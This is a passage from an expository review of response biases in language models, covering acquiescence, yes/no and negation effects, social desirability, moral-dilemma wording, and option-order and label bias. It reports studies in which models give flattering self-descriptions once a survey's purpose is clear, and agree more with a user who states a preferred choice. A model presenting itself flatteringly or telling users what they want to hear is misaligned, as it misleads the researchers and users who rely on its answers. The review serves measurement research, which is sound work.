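The results change when researchers ask one model to answer as many different people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) examined 37 models as substitutes for human survey respondents. They used a Lithuanian survey of 263 employees, with 68 items on work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. They gave each model 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education and position, and asked it to fill in the questionnaire as that person.

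On a smaller panel of 30 employees, the correlation between each model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was negative for all 31 models tested, with an average of −.52. The personality study found positive correlations, but it compared different models, while this study compared different employees played by the same model. The 30 profiles give the model 30 different attitudes, while any bias of its own stays much the same and so drops out of the correlation. When 56 models each answer once, their biases differ and their attitudes may hardly differ at all.

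A negative correlation shows that a model's answers follow the direction of the items, but those answers may still be wrong about the person. For the item "I don't like changes", a model's average answer for an employee correlated at only .05 with the employee's real answer. It correlated at −.72 with how relevant the employee had said recent changes at work were to them. For the employees' real answers, that correlation was −.14, so the models had stereotyped employees based on one line of their profiles.

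A model's own bias still shifts the level of its answers. To measure this bias, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged each model's raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as researchers do with balanced scales in people. They then compared each model's average with the human average, in human standard deviations. On average, the models agreed more than people did by .24 standard deviations, with results ranging from −.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

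Eight of the 37 models agreed less than people did, including all six from Anthropic. All four OpenAI models in the main comparison agreed more than people did. This fits the finding that response biases differ in direction across models, and suggests that a developer's methods may influence the direction.

Models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, a larger difference than the one in agreement. They chose the midpoint 17 points more often. Reversed items don't correct this tendency, because it moves both high and low answers towards the middle.

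Telling six models to use the full scale, vary like a real person and avoid being too agreeable did not fix the problem. Their answers spread out somewhat more, but the excess agreement rose from .21 to .33 standard deviations. Averaging the answers of all 37 models for each employee also failed. The result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did. It had lost much of the variation between employees and, the researchers suggest, kept the errors that the models shared.

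The size of one model's bias depends on how researchers obtain the answers. A follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), compared two services that offer a model called GPT-6 Luna. The excess agreement was .53 human standard deviations with the service that generates text and 1.48 with the one that returns a probability for every point on the scale. This isn't a clean test of the answer format, because the prompts also differed and the researchers could not confirm that the two services run the same model. The difference is still a good reason not to treat b as a fixed property of a model.

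### A bias that looks like a trait

*Social desirability* is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Suppose a model's true conscientiousness is average, a 3, but it shifts each answer one point in the flattering direction. It gives a 4 to a statement about finishing tasks on time and a 2 to a statement about leaving them undone. Recoding turns the 2 into a 4, so a balanced scale gives the model a score of 4, the same as a respondent who really is conscientious.

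Calling this shift d, with a positive value for a higher score, the keying model becomes

F = θ + d + b

R = 2m − θ − d + b

Half the difference between F and R, plus the midpoint m, is now θ + d. Reversing half the items removes b but leaves d unchanged, and adding more items of either kind doesn't reduce d. Meyer and colleagues note that, for the same reason, differences in social desirability would count as trait variance in their analysis. Their estimate that traits account for 10 to 19 percent of the variance in language models may therefore be too high.

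The effect became widely known through Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models that are now several generations old, and varied how many questions each prompt contained. GPT-4's answers became much more flattering when it saw 20 questions together:

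| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models shifted in the desirable direction. With ten questions per prompt instead of one, the change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, .98 for Llama 3 and .18 for the older Llama 2.

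The likely reason is that several questions together reveal what the questionnaire is for. Given five of its items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once, even when the prompt contained only one question. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, attributed the behaviour to the training data and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The experiments did not test that explanation.

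These results may also help explain why models clustered near the midpoint of every trait in the study of 56 models. Its main condition presented each item in a new conversation, the format in which GPT-4 had given its least flattering answers. Consistency between items on a balanced scale would then be low partly because little in a single item would lead the models to describe themselves in any particular way.

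The bias toward flattering answers stayed about the same when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items, shuffled their order and tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2. A paraphrased statement about being hard-working still describes the same trait, so the flattering answer does not change.

Reversing every item reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to .54 standard deviations, while making every item forward-keyed reduced it only to 1.15. If a growing tendency to agree, or acquiescence, explained the difference between .54 and 1.15, it would have lowered the first figure and raised the second by the same amount, and their average, about .85, would be the part due to social desirability. This estimate is rough, because the reversed items contained negations and may have differed in other ways, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that acquiescence can't explain the whole shift.

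### Attempts to remove social desirability

Survey researchers can reduce social desirability bias in people by asking what someone else would think. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, with three language models playing respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. They reworded ten questions, on subjects such as health insurance and refugees, to ask how "this respondent" would answer. Some of the new versions also used more neutral words.

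For two of the three models, the rewording brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. But the effects varied so much between questions that most of the improvements might not carry over to others. The exception was the third-person form on its own, which reliably helped Llama-3.1-8B and, on one of the two measures, GPT-4.1-mini. Reversing the questions had mixed results, and asking the model to be sincere didn't consistently help. On every question with a clearly desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so the study can't fully separate a bias toward desirable answers from a political leaning.

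Another method that works with people is to hide the purpose of the question. In a *factorial survey experiment*, respondents judge short descriptions of imaginary people whose characteristics vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each characteristic affected the judgments. A respondent who would never admit to a prejudice may still reveal it across many judgments. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) reports four of these experiments, run with about 500 people each and with eleven open-weight models.

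The descriptions did not affect the models in the same way as the human respondents. In one experiment, German respondents felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models reversed this and rated people from Syria as closer than people from Poland or Ukraine. Such effects were strongest in models tuned to follow instructions and on widely discussed subjects such as gender and race. Yet biases against the same kinds of groups appeared in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming a disadvantaged group triggers behaviour the models learned in training.

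In people, social desirability bias means giving an answer that departs from a view they really hold. A model that favours Syrians in one task and shows prejudice in another may have no single view behind both, so it is harder to say which of the two results is biased. Still, the results show that indirect questions can't be relied on to remove the effect of social desirability.

Making the options equally flattering is more promising. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair describe different traits that are about equally desirable, and the respondent says which statement is more accurate and by how much. If social desirability raises the appeal of both statements equally, its effect cancels in the comparison, much as acquiescence cancels between forward-keyed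 and reverse-keyed items.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They answered once after being told to be honest and once after being told to make the best possible impression. When the models rated the 60 statements separately, the second instruction shifted their scores significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the statements were presented in matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Because the models were told to look good, the test shows how easily each format can be faked, not how much a model flatters itself without being asked.

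The pairs recovered the invented people's profiles somewhat less accurately than the separate ratings did, though most of the correlations with the true profiles were still .50 or higher. The comparison slightly favored the ratings, because they produced 60 answers and the pairs produced only 30.

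## Experiments with yes/no, agreement and reversed wording in language models

Some language models lean towards agreement on questionnaires, and others lean away from it. Researchers have also tested for this by asking models yes/no questions in opposite forms, often on subjects where the researchers know the right answer. They have not found one direction that holds everywhere, and the same model can lean towards Yes on one set of questions and No on another.

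The early reports disagreed. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported a bias towards Yes. A year later, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The models generally did not reproduce human response biases, as Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) recount in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Training on human feedback had made them less sensitive to rewordings that sway people, but more sensitive to changes that should make no difference. Only 176 of the questions tested acquiescence, and they used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make the meaning of Yes unclear.

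### One legal question in five phrasings

Daniel Braun ran a much larger test in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. The study took 7,595 two-option questions in English, German and Polish and put each one to five models in five phrasings, which makes about 38,000 variations. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, such as judging a contract clause or deciding whether a sentence defines a term. For a clause that is either valid or void, the phrasings would be:

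| Phrasing | Question | What No means |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, valid or void? | |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Void |
| Agree | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Void |
| Negated | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Unclear |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | Valid |

If models acquiesced, they would accept the first option ("valid") more often when asked whether they agreed with it. In English they accepted it less often. The table gives each answer as a percentage of the English questions:

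| Model | Second option, neutral | No, yes/no | No, agree | No, negated | No, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 51 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 20 | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 58 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 53 | 43 |

In 19 of the 20 comparisons, the models chose No more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral phrasing. Four of the five models did so even when No meant agreeing with the claim. Braun concluded that the models favour the word No whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The phrasing also changed the answers in German and Polish, but without a clear pattern. The experiment used only legal texts and one phrasing per condition, so the English result may not hold for other subjects or wordings.

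The last column is also weaker evidence for a No bias than it looks. In the disagree phrasing, No means the first option, so the natural comparison is with how often the model chose the first option in the neutral phrasing. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 86 percent of the time in the neutral phrasing, but said No to the disagree question only 41 percent of the time. In all five models, No was less common than this baseline. All four yes/no phrasings shifted answers towards the second option, whether that option required a Yes or a No.

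Part of that shift may come from the neutral question, which always listed the options in the same order. When Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether clauses capped a party's liability or left it uncapped, it answered "Cap" 1,241 times out of 1,246, although only half of the clauses capped liability. The yes/no phrasing raised its accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. For this model and task, the extra No answers mostly corrected a bias in the neutral question.

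The agree and disagree phrasings can also be compared with each other, as in the survey experiment where agreement with two opposite statements about crime totaled 117 percent. If a model had no bias towards Yes or No and understood both phrasings correctly, its percentages of Yes answers to the two phrasings would add up to 100. In English, they added up to between 120 and 130 for four of the models and 98 for GPT-4o. The totals ranged from 85 to 134 in German and from 107 to 162 in Polish. Paired this way, the counts suggest a bias towards Yes, although the same counts suggest a bias towards No when paired differently. Parikh (2026) objects more generally in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* that Braun's design cannot separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree.

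### Why a model may contradict itself

A model that answers Yes to both a claim and its reversal may be biased towards the word Yes. It may also have mishandled the negation in the reversal, for example by answering as if the word "not" were missing. Or the two questions may not be exact opposites, in which case someone can sensibly answer yes to both, as with "Should I have tea?" and "Should I have coffee?"

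These causes affect a paraphrase ensemble differently. Suppose a model would give a claim a probability of .80 if nothing went wrong, and that every paraphrase worded in the same direction gets the same answer. In the third row below, the model accepts both alternatives, giving Yes a probability of .80 for one and .70 for the other.

| Cause | Yes to the claim | Yes to the reversal | Average, all in the original direction | Average, half reversed |
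|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of .10 towards Yes | .90 | .30 | .90 | .80 |
| "Not" ignored in the reversal | .80 | .80 | .80 | .50 |
| Reversal is not an exact opposite | .80 | .70 | .80 | .55 |

As in the Danube example, reversing half of the paraphrases cancels a bias towards Yes. But if the model ignores "not", the balanced average is badly wrong, while the average of paraphrases worded in one direction is correct as long as none of them contains a negation. If all of them were negated, they would all give the same wrong answer, .20, after recoding.

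When the reversal isn't an exact opposite, both averages can be right, but they measure different things. The .80 indicates that the first alternative is acceptable, and the .55 indicates that the model slightly prefers it to the second.

The paraphrases agree with one another in all three cases, so their agreement doesn't identify the cause. Neither does the earlier formula for the bias, which gives a pull towards Yes in every case (.10, .30 and .25). Researchers need to vary something else, such as whether the claims are true or false. A pull towards Yes adds Yes answers to both kinds of claim, while a model that ignores "not" answers Yes to both a true claim and its negation, and No to both a false claim and its negation. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the extra Yes and No answers from ignoring "not" cancel out and leave no overall lean.

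### Negation and the word No

Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 short logic questions about words like "probably" and "might", and gave them to 29 models. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, is it true that Savir might be there? They asked about both valid and invalid inferences, each in a positive form ("Is it true that…?") and a negated form ("Is it false that…?"). Yes is therefore the right answer to a positive question about a valid inference and to a negated question about an invalid one.

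The researchers measured answer bias as accuracy where Yes is right minus accuracy where No is right. They measured trouble with negation as accuracy on positive questions minus accuracy on negated ones. A model that always says Yes scores +1 on bias and 0 on negation trouble. One that reasons perfectly but ignores every negation scores 0 and +1. Real models had different mixtures of the two:

| Model | Answer bias | Trouble with negation |
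|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +.84 | −.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +.73 | +.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +.10 | +.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −.20 | +.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −.34 | +.30 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −.66 | +.32 |

Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance both on questions where Yes was right and on questions where No was right. Negation was not the main reason so few did. When Hasan and colleagues used only the positive questions to recalculate each model's accuracy on the worse of these two sets, the result correlated at .90 with the original figure, and only one more model beat chance. The bias tended to shrink as models got larger in three of four model families, though never steadily, and it grew in the fourth. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results describe quick answers.

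The content of a question mattered too. On the easiest inference, from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards Yes. On one of the hardest, which wrongly concludes that two events will probably both happen because each probably will, 13 leaned towards Yes and 16 towards No. A model's tendency to answer Yes or No seems to matter most when it can't work out the answer, similar to the old finding that people fall back on acquiescence when they are uncertain.

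The wording of the negation made a large difference. The models were right 52.3 percent of the time when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6 percent of the time when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 percent to 17.5 percent. Yes was the right answer to about a quarter of the questions, and the model answered Yes to 23.5 percent of them with the first wording and 84.5 percent with the second.

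The score of 17.5 percent is far below chance because the model usually answered as though the negation were absent. That reading may be reasonable, since "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" often works as an invitation to agree, and a person who says yes to it usually means that Savir might be there. Whether the problem is mishandled negation or an inexact reversal, a researcher who balanced a set of prompts by adding "not" to half of them could introduce a larger error than the one they meant to cancel.

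### A correction that needs known answers

Bias also changes with the subject and with the rest of the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of yes/no questions. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other set gave a sentence of context before each question, such as saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier and then asking whether Chao is helping Yan. Yes was the right answer to half the questions in each set.

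When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards Yes on general knowledge, and three leaned towards No on the questions with context. Adding a line of instructions and two worked examples, one answered Yes and one No, changed the MPT family's lean from Yes to No on general knowledge and reversed the Falcon family's lean on the questions with context. The examples usually reduced the bias, but not for MPT.

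Bhatt and Ivanova then tried to remove the bias by adjusting the answer-token probabilities. In their generic correction, they measured the log-probabilities a model gave Yes and No without a question, and subtracted them from the ones it gave after each question. In their specific correction, they compared the average log-probabilities of Yes and No over 80 percent of the questions, and used the difference to adjust the answers to the other 20 percent. If Yes averaged 0.8 higher than No, for example, subtracting 0.4 from Yes and adding 0.4 to No would make the averages equal. They repeated this five times so that each question was held out once.

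| Questions and prompt | Bias, generic correction | Bias, specific correction | Accuracy, specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, question only | −151% | −102% | +1.4% |
| General knowledge, with examples | −56% | −93% | +7.2% |
| With context, question only | −136% | −91% | +2.1% |
| With context, with examples | −208% | −106% | +5.3% |

The figures are changes relative to the uncorrected answers. A change of −100% removes the average bias, and −208% replaces it with a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction. Only the specific correction, not the generic one, worked well everywhere. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the combination of model, questions and prompt, rather than from a fixed preference for one word.

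This correction relies on knowing that half of the answers should be Yes. For attitude questions, nobody knows the right share, and forcing the averages to be equal could erase a real opinion. A researcher could avoid this problem by pairing every claim with its exact opposite, since half of the answers should then be Yes whatever the model's opinions. The correction would then be close to averaging the log-odds of the two forms, and it would depend just as much on the reversals being exact.

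### Moral dilemmas, for models and people

Comparing language models with human respondents makes it easier to judge whether two questions are really opposites. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to models and people in four studies. They found that most of the models were biased towards answering No, and so could reverse their advice when the question was reworded, while people did not share this bias.

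The researchers also had to separate a preference for the word No from a preference for doing nothing. Suppose respondents are asked to imagine having a job that they hate but that helps many people. A respondent who prefers inaction will say no to "Do you quit?" and yes to "Do you stay?", while one who favours the word No will say no to both.

The models tended both to answer No and to prefer inaction. When helping others required a change, they chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When helping required only carrying on as before, the four models chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average, while people stayed at around half, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Asking equally often whether to quit and whether to stay would cancel a pull towards No but leave the preference for inaction in the average. Whether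 that preference counts as a bias or as part of the model's moral stance is an ethical question.

In one study, 491 people and four language models judged everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Some versions asked whether the person would be in the wrong for doing something, and others asked whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. 404 Media reports that the gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

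These two questions aren't strictly opposites, since going to a friend's party and staying at home may both be fine. But the people in this study read the same questions and showed only a small gap. So the inexact wording can't account for most of the models' bias, unless the models were much more likely than people to treat both choices as acceptable.

The last of the four studies compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases come from, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version trained for general chatbot use preferred inaction and the word No. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

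Bhatt and Ivanova found nearly the opposite. Models tuned to follow instructions were less biased on average than the untuned versions, on both sets of questions and with both kinds of prompt. The reduction ranged from .04 to .17 on a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer. Their questions had right answers, and instruction tuning may help a model find them. A dilemma often has no right answer, so a habit acquired in training can affect the answer more. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models.

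### "Right?" and "maybe?"

People often ask a question in a way that reveals the answer they want. Parikh tested what this does to 106 models, using 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. The prompts asked neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?"), with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or with a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Every model had to reply Yes or No, and Parikh asked about both options in each pair. Averaged over the models and over both options, the percentage of Yes answers was:

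| Wording | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

If exactly one option had to be better, a model with no bias would say Yes half of the time. By that standard, the neutral questions show a pull towards No of 2 points in the first row and 19 in the second, and a pull towards Yes of 21 in the third. The rows cover almost the same models, and the differences between them can be explained without any change in bias. A model can approve of both names when asked whether to go with one, and may decline to rank them when it sees both. Some replies that begin with No are refusals to choose, so Parikh draws conclusions only from the share of Yes answers.

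Comparing two tags within one row avoids much of this problem. In every wording, at least 102 models agreed more with the tentative tag than with the confident one, by 20.6 to 29.6 points on average. The effect of "right?" compared with the neutral question was less uniform. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that it ranged from +32 to −32 points across the first 45 models.

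Newer models tend to agree less when the user adds "right?" to the first wording. The tag's effect on agreement went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose above the neutral level in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with the tag and 48 points more with the plain statement. The newer models seem to resist the "right?" wording rather than the user's preference.

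Parikh also checked whether these effects came from the words Yes and No by asking for the letters A and B instead, with each letter meaning Yes half the time. Of 49 models with a clear negative effect, 48 still had one, so the newer models' resistance is not a habit of saying No. The positive effects mostly shrank, from +32 to +4 points in MythoMax and from +16 to zero in Qwen-2.5-72B, which suggests that much of the older models' agreement was a habit of saying Yes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also separates the effect of the word from the effects of its position and the verdict it expresses.

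The gap between the two tags may arise in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In four open training pipelines, whose developers publish the model after each stage, no model had a clear gap before post-training. By the end of it, all four agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 10 to 28 points. None of them resisted "right?", so these pipelines probably lack whatever causes that resistance in newer commercial models.

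Using the two tags equally often in an ensemble wouldn't cancel their effects, because the effects are not equal and opposite. In the first row of the table, the questions with tags average 54.5 percent, compared with 48 percent for the neutral question.

### "More", "less" and "equal"

Arithmetic questions have known answers, so it is easier to tell which wording gives the right one than with questions of opinion. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems comparing two people, for example by the hours each spent on home repairs, and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral. Others used "more", "less" or "equal" in a direct question ("Did Person A spend more…?") or in a passing remark, such as that Person A often spends more.

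To measure a pull towards "more", the researchers counted how often a model gave that answer in comparisons where it was wrong. Answers were skewed towards "more" even with neutral prompts. When the neutral wording came at the start, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 26 percent of these comparisons, and Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, did so in 93 percent. The models rarely answered "equal" by mistake.

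Answers shifted towards whichever comparison word appeared in the prompt. In most models, "more" increased errors towards "more" and "less" increased errors towards "less", while "equal" raised mistaken answers of "equal" from almost none to as many as 94 percent. The choice of word generally mattered more than whether it came at the start or end of the prompt. Larger models were less affected, although a remark containing "equal" still led to errors. Having the models reason step by step before answering reduced the effect most, and this worked better in free text than in a fixed data format.

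These errors don't require a negation or a preference for Yes, and the questions are unambiguous. Using "more" in half of the prompts and "less" in the other half would cancel the effects of the two words only if they were equally strong. Even then, the average would keep any bias towards "more" that the model has when the prompt contains neither word.

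## Experiments with the order and labels of answer options

In many prompts, the model has to answer with a letter instead of a word such as Yes or "more". The first option is usually labelled A, so a model that picks A too often may have an option-label bias towards the letter or a position bias towards the first option. As long as the first option is always A, both biases lead to the same answers, and researchers can't tell them apart by rewording the question.

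With two options, X and Y, there are four ways to arrange the contents and the letters. Let θ be the model's stance, measured as the log-odds of choosing X. Let p be the pull towards the first option and a the pull towards the letter A. If the three simply add up, the prompts give:

| Prompt | Log-odds of X |
|---|---|
| A. X, then B. Y | θ + p + a |
| A. Y, then B. X | θ − p − a |
| B. X, then A. Y | θ + p − a |
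| B. Y, then A. X | θ − p + a |

Swapping the contents under fixed letters compares the top two rows. Their average is θ, so both biases cancel, but half their difference is p + a, which doesn't show how large each bias is. Swapping only the letters compares "A. X, then B. Y" with "B. X, then A. Y". Half the difference between these is a, but their average still contains p. Moving each letter together with its content isolates p in the same way and leaves a in the average. Any three of the four prompts are enough to calculate θ, p and a, and the fourth tests whether the effects are additive.

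In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three Llama 3.1 models sort 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution. One test reordered the contents of the answer options but kept the letters in place, and another moved each letter along with its content. Across these tests and a third with a reversed question, 5 to 25 percent of the classifications changed, with fewer changes in the larger models.

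### Census questions in every order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how much a model's survey answers can depend on the order and labels of the answer options. They asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, and recorded the rescaled token probabilities of the answer letters. They kept the letters in place and repeated each question with the answer options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many.

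If only the content mattered, a model would pick each letter equally often across all the orders. The researchers therefore defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A. On a two-option question, a model that always answers A scores .50. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in models tuned to follow instructions as in untuned ones. The bias also persisted when the researchers randomised where A stood in the list, so it was at least partly a bias towards the letter.

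One example is a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. With Yes as option A, the model gives A a probability of .82 and B .11. With No as option A, the probabilities are .80 for A and .15 for B. When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of Yes is .88 in the first order and .16 in the second. The average is .52, although most people in the census answer No.

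When the researchers averaged over the orders, the untuned models' answers to every question were close to uniform, with each option about equally likely. Tuned models' answers were further from uniform but not consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, whose answers were most similar to people's, was closer to the census than to a uniform answer on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This undermines the popular practice of comparing a model's answers with those of different groups to find out whose opinions it represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appear to agree most with whichever group's answers are closest to uniform. For example, Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that untuned models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups gave the most evenly spread answers in the surveys that study used.

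For the question about giving birth, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives .54, so the model seems to have little stance on it. But a small model that almost always answers A will look uniform after averaging, whatever its stance. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the unadjusted answers than it is evidence that the models have no opinions.

### The letter or the place

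Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used questions with known answers to find out which bias matters more. They first moved every correct answer on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, to the same letter. The accuracy of the models, in percent, changed a great deal:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
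|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The letters kept their usual places here, so the table shows the two biases combined. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues measured a model's accuracy when the right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer. This suggests that the letters were the main cause, because if position had been, shuffling the letters should have evened out the accuracies and removing them should have made little difference.

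Position bias was less regular. Without letters, Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias. Two of the Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three tests, which suggests that their position bias had been counteracting their option-label bias. Leaving out the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a good general remedy. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled did not help, and having it reason step by step helped only a little.

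Labels also matter in questionnaires without right answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models. They kept the options in order but labelled them with ordinary numbers, Roman numerals, capital letters, lowercase letters or codes such as x1. In most of the models, changing the labels shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item did, so an ensemble that varied only the item's wording would have left out the larger source of error.

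### Reversed scales and relabelled dilemmas

Some models favour the end of the list instead of the beginning. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine instruction-tuned models, asking each version of a question 25 times. When they reversed the order of the options, all nine models chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was more than 2,000 percent. People show a last-option effect mainly when they hear the options read aloud.

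It isn't clear how much of this is position bias, because the paper describes the reversal in two different ways. In the method description, the numbers stay in order while the answer text moves, so "very important" goes from 1 to the highest number. In the sample prompt, each number moves with its text, so "4=Not important at all" comes before "1=Very important". The first procedure would mix position bias with option-label bias, while the second would measure position bias alone. The sample prompt also moves "Don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning.

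For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed the answers more than any other alteration. Larger models' answers changed less. After an alteration, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5 percent on average.

An unbalanced set of questions can make a label or position bias look like a moral value. In an earlier study, Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, with the choices labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the outcomes were not evenly split between the two labels. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios that varied the number of lives, and spared the pets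 in 6,278 of the 8,317 that set pets against humans. A model that always answered Case 1 would therefore have seemed to prefer larger groups to smaller ones and pets to humans.

Oh and Demberg changed the labels to (A) and (B) without changing the scenarios. Llama-2-7B then almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. They next generated a balanced set of scenarios and counted how often a model's choice changed after an alteration to the prompt:

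| Model | (A) and (B) replace Case 1 and Case 2 | Labels swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 37% | 19% |

A model whose choices depended only on the contents of the scenarios would pick the same scenario whatever their order or labels, apart from the randomness in how it generates text. Mistral-7B seems to have chosen mostly by position. Swapping the scenarios changed 78 percent of its choices, while swapping only the labels changed 10 percent, no more than new separators between parts of the prompt did.

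Llama-3.1-70B had the opposite pattern, with more changes when the labels moved than when the contents did. Its position and label biases may have pulled in opposite directions, nearly cancelling in the original prompt and when the contents moved but adding up when the labels moved. Alternatively, listing Case 2 before Case 1 may simply have confused the model.

### Position bias in model judges

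Developers often use one language model to pick the better of two answers written by other models. The standard test for position bias is to swap the order of the answers and check whether the judging model still picks the same one.

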